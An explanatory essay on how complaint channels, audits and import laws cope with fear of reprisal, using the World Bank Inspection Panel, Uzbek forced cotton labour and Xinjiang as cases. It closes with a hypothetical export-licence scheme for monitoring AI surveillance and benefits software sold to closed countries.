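The World Bank's Inspection Panel investigates complaints from communities that say they were harmed because the Bank broke its own rules. It was the first independent body of its kind at any international organisation, according to IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). A separate office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, handles complaints about the Bank Group's support for private companies.

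A complaint to the Panel must come from at least two people living in the project's country, according to the Accountability Console, an online guide to bodies like the Panel. They cannot be anonymous, but the Panel will keep their names confidential if they ask. The Panel decides whether the complaint is admissible, and the Bank's board must approve any investigation. If the Panel finds that the Bank broke its rules, the Bank's managers agree on a plan of action with the borrowing government. The Panel has no mandate to recommend remedies itself.

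The people who read the complaint do not work for the government it concerns, which avoids the main weakness of a state-run channel. The Bank can also withhold money. But it has its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with a borrower, and the Panel can examine only projects that the Bank finances or is considering.

The Panel had received only 186 complaints by May 2026, about six a year. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), a review of whether to merge the complaint bodies, finds this low for the size of the Bank's portfolio compared with other development banks. Borrowers do not have to tell people that the Panel exists, and many people do not know when the Bank is paying for a project. The Panel's admissibility rules are also stricter than those of similar bodies. All these obstacles exist in free countries too, so the low total is weak evidence that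 people are afraid to complain.

Sorting the complaints by civic-space rating would be more informative. A researcher could do this because the World Bank Inspection Panel publishes its cases by project and country, but would have to divide by the number of Bank projects in each country. Otherwise, a closed country could show few complaints simply because the Bank hardly lends there. At least some complaints concern closed countries. In April 2025 the Panel registered one about the Rogun dam in Tajikistan, a country that CIVICUS's *The Civic Space Crisis* lists among those downgraded to closed.

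The World Bank's Inspection Panel has had guidelines on reprisals since 2016 and was the first such body to issue them, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *World Bank accountability mechanisms look to improve complainant protection* explains that staff assess the risks and may, for example, suspend contact with complainants to protect them. The Bank has a "zero tolerance" policy on retaliation, but it has no police and depends on the borrowing government not to retaliate.

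### Cotton in Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan's government used to force roughly a million people a year to pick cotton, including teachers, nurses and students. In 2013 some of them complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about a farming project the Bank was funding. According to Human Rights Watch's *We Can't Refuse to Pick Cotton* (2017), the Bank then required the government to obey laws against forced and child labour in project areas, and promised outside monitoring and a way for victims to complain.

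The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that brings together governments, employers and unions, did the monitoring in partnership with the government. The labour ministry and a state-controlled union federation ran the complaint channels.

Figures in *Measuring Forced Labour in an Authoritarian Context* (Lasslett and Gstrein, 2018) allow a rare estimate of how often people report abuse under repression. The ILO's data implied that about 336,000 people picked cotton against their will in the 2017 harvest. The complaint channels received 37 queries about forced labour, or about one for every 9,000 victims. Some of these queries may have come from the ILO's monitors.

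Only about a quarter of the population knew the channels existed. If forced pickers were as well informed as everyone else, about 84,000 of them knew, yet there was only about one query for every 2,300 of those who did. Low awareness would therefore cut the number of queries by a factor of four, which leaves most of the silence unexplained. Fear probably explains much of the rest. Two years earlier, people had told human rights groups that they had seen advertisements for a complaint hotline but would never use it, according to The Diplomat's *What's the Verdict on Forced Labor in Uzbekistan's Cotton Harvest* (2015). Some may also have thought complaining was pointless.

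The ILO also went to the fields, but its teams included an official from the union federation, who left during interviews but stayed on the site. The interviewer showed each picker a government letter approving the research, then had about 15 minutes to ask 63 questions, and recorded the picker's first name and phone number. In 2016 the ILO remarked that many interviewees "appeared to have been briefed in advance". It based its estimate that 87% of pickers had volunteered in 2017 on a telephone poll, in a country known for tapping phones. Just Style's *ILO defends Uzbekistan cotton reporting methods* reports that the ILO called its methods "rigorous".

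Independent activists worked on a much smaller scale. The Uzbek-German Forum for Human Rights, based in Berlin, had 22 monitors in the 2015 harvest. They held 98 long interviews in private, spoke briefly to about 400 other people and collected leaked documents. They could describe the threats that officials made, and in 2016 they found schools sending children of 13 and 14 to pick cotton in districts where the Bank was paying for irrigation. But they had not chosen places or people at random, so they could not calculate a national total as the ILO could. One of the ILO's earlier surveys had covered 10,350 adults.

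Human Rights Watch (2017) notes that many of the ILO's findings on the 2016 harvest matched the activists' evidence, but the ILO described people as "reluctant" where the activists called them forced. The summary of the ILO's 2017 report mentioned only "a certain number" of coerced pickers and left out the figure of 336,000.

The activists suffered badly for gathering evidence. In 2015 the authorities jailed one monitor, Uktam Pardaev, for two months. Another, Dmitry Tikhonov, fled the country after his home burned and he faced charges, according to the Coalition for Human Rights in Development. In June 2016 Tikhonov and a third monitor, Elena Urlaeva, put their names to a complaint about a $40 million Bank Group loan to a textile company. The two other complainants, one of them a forced labourer, asked for confidentiality, according to Solidarity Center's *Coalition to World Bank*. In March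 2017 police detained Urlaeva and sent her to a psychiatric hospital for three weeks. She believed they wanted to stop her meeting the Bank and the ILO. Human rights groups had asked the Bank to include protection for independent monitors in its loan agreements, but it refused.

Conditions in Uzbekistan's cotton fields improved after a new president took office in 2016. In 2019 Uzbek activists carried out the ILO's monitoring for the first time, and the ILO counted 102,000 forced pickers, 40% fewer than in 2018, according to Apparel Views' *ILO reports fall in forced labour in Uzbek cotton fields*. For the 2021 harvest, the ILO estimated that 99% of pickers had worked voluntarily. The Uzbek-German Forum, which had disputed the ILO's optimism for years, also found no systematic forced labour that season, which made the ILO's estimate more credible. An international coalition then ended a boycott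 that 331 brands had supported, according to BEARR Trust's *The cotton curse*.

Some coercion remains. *Forced Labor In Central Asian Cotton Fields Disrupts Schools, Hospitals* (2025) reports that a teacher said during the 2025 harvest that staff had orders to say, if asked, that they had come voluntarily. *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through Mechanization?* (2026), by the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights, describes the cases as isolated.

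It is hard to say how much the complaint to the Panel contributed, because the boycott and the change of president came in the same period. The Bank did not suspend its irrigation loan after activists sent it evidence of forced labour in the 2015 harvest.

A channel like this could help people harmed by an AI system that a development bank pays for. The World Bank supported Jordan's Takaful programme, so families wrongly excluded by the programme's algorithm could in principle complain to the Panel, if they could link the harm to a breach of the Bank's policies. When a police force buys cameras with its own budget, the people affected have no foreign lender to complain to.

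### Why auditors left Xinjiang

Companies often hire auditors to inspect the distant factories they buy from. In September 2020 five firms, including Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, said they would no longer inspect factories in Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). The Better Cotton Initiative, which certifies cotton, left the region the next month and called it "an increasingly untenable operating environment".

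Labour audits depend on private conversations with workers, and in Xinjiang these had become dangerous for everyone involved. The Week's *At least 5 organizations say they won't help brands audit supply chains* reports that auditors had been detained. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a US Labor Department official told companies that no audit could take place there without government oversight and that managers let employees talk only when they already knew what the employees would say.

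Audits under these conditions could do harm by reassuring buyers. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) points out that the retailer Costco said it had relied on a factory audit when it ordered baby pyjamas from Hetian Taida, a company implicated in forced labour. Suppose half the factories in a region use forced labour, and auditors pass 95% of those because workers are afraid to speak, and 98% of the others. A pass then lowers the chance of forced labour only from 50% to about 49%, but a buyer may treat it as proof that there is none.

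The auditors' departure did not free anyone, and it left fewer outsiders in the region. But it shows that inspections can depend on witnesses as much as complaint systems do. Someone auditing an AI camera system would face the same problem if they had to ask detainees what happened after it flagged them.

### Reversing the burden of proof

In response, the US Congress stopped requiring officials to prove forced labour case by case. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, involves forced labour. The importer can overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence.

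*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways importers can get goods released. They can show that the law does not apply, because nothing in the product came from Xinjiang or a listed company, or they can accept that it applies and prove that nobody was forced to work. If customs officers only suspect a link, the importer has 30 days to respond. Officers may run isotopic tests, which use chemical traces to check where materials such as cotton were grown. Importers who take the second route can fail because a single supplier's record is missing.

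The first route depends on geography, which documents and laboratory tests can establish without testimony from workers. The second requires an importer to prove that there was no coercion, and it is hard to see how one could do that where nobody can interview workers freely. The law therefore works mainly by getting companies to buy elsewhere.

US customs had detained 16,755 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion by August 2025, according to *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act After Three Years*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. McAllister and colleagues report 17,651 detentions and 10,959 refusals from October 2024 to April 2026. The two detention totals are not comparable because customs began counting individual import transactions in January 2026, according to GHY's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard* (2026).

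Enforcement also depends on politics. Customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, and the government added no companies to the list between January 2025 and July 2026. It then added 43 at once, bringing the total to 187, according to *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026).

The law has changed what Americans buy. The BBC tested tomato paste labelled as Italian and found Chinese tomatoes in some packages sold in Britain and the European Union but in none from the United States. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41% in 2021 to about 25%.

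Critics can reasonably object that much of the trade has moved rather than stopped. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45% of companies that had a shipment stopped said they had sent it to another country. Large Chinese solar manufacturers run separate production lines for the American market and can sell the rest elsewhere. The law is also expensive for honest importers, who may pay storage fees for months while they collect documents. It can also hurt Xinjiang businesses that don't use forced labor, and their employees, because they have no safe way to prove that the work is voluntary.

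Whether Uyghurs are better off is uncertain. CSIS credits international pressure, including the law, with some reduction in detentions and checkpoints. But official Chinese figures suggest that the state arranged more than 3 million transfers of workers in 2023, more than the year before. CSIS advises extreme scepticism towards anyone who claims to know the law's overall effect on Uyghurs, for the same reason that the auditors left. Uyghur groups abroad strongly support the law.

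### A licence to sell AI to closed countries

Since 2021 the European Union has required a licence to export surveillance technology that is not on its standard control list if a national authority warns the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. Exporters must also report what their own checks reveal about these risks. The rule covers tools for covert surveillance, so it would not normally apply to software that scores benefit claims. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring licences to export some face recognition systems.

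The US government has used the Uyghur Act against companies accused of links to surveillance. In October 2026 it added three companies from the Chinese genomics group BGI to the Act's list, according to Newsroom America. The listing keeps their goods out of the United States but does not stop them from supplying police forces elsewhere.

As an illustration, suppose a group of exporting countries went further and reversed the burden of proof for sellers of AI:

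1. A company applies to sell face recognition or benefits-scoring software to a public body in a closed country.
2. The licensing office presumes that victims there cannot safely report mistakes. It refuses the licence unless the company can show another way to find them.
3. The company submits a monitoring plan, and the buyer signs a contract that allows it.
4. A laboratory chosen by the office, and paid from a common fund, tries out the monitoring in a small pilot.
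5. The office grants a licence for one year. The company must stop updates and technical support if the monitoring fails, or if it reveals harm that the buyer will not correct.

A benefits system might pass. To prevent anyone from rewriting old decisions, the company could send the codes that protect its log to an office abroad. It would not have to send the claimants' names. The laboratory could submit invented claims for which it knew the right decisions. If the system decided all of 300 such claims correctly, and they were chosen to resemble real ones, its error rate would probably be below 1%. Auditors could also compare a random sample of real refusals with tax and wage records. Officials might recognise the invented claims and treat them better, so neither check would be enough alone.

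The office should give no weight to a low number of complaints on a government hotline, a sample of files that the buyer picked, or interviews held with an official nearby. Uzbekistan and Xinjiang are good reasons to exclude all such evidence. A high accuracy score from the seller's own tests would not be enough either, because it doesn't measure how the buyer uses the software.

Police face recognition would be much harder to approve. Volunteers could walk past the cameras to measure how often the software confused them with people on a watch list. But only the police and the person they stopped would know what happened next, and the police could leave an arrest out of the records. An honest licensing office would have to refuse almost every sale. The seller cannot change what the police do with a match, whereas a clothing company can avoid the Uyghur Act by buying cotton elsewhere.

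Refusing to sell could also harm families who have done nothing wrong, because a welfare office that could not buy better software might keep relying on a worse system or on clerks who take bribes. A buyer with nothing to hide might still object to foreign monitoring on grounds of sovereignty.

Sellers not covered by the rule would take business from those that are. Suppose closed countries plan to buy 20 systems, 12 of them from companies that need a licence. Two of those 12 buyers accept monitoring, one gives up, and nine switch to a supplier that doesn't require it. The countries still install 19 systems, 17 of them without outside monitoring. Pakistan replaced Sandvine with Geedge, which shows that this risk is real. If the new supplier's software makes more mistakes, the rule could increase the harm.

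The exporting countries could reduce this by closing their own markets to any company that sells unmonitored systems to closed countries, much as the Uyghur Act does with listed companies. That would matter to a camera maker with large sales in Europe, but hardly to a firm like Geedge, whose customers are mostly authoritarian governments. Closing markets could also bring retaliation. China blacklisted six American companies in August 2026 after the United States expanded the Uyghur Act list, according to *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List* (Lawler, 2026).

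Licences would work best for systems that need a supplier's servers, updates or engineers. If a police force downloads a free face recognition model and runs it on its own computers, a licensing office has no seller to question.
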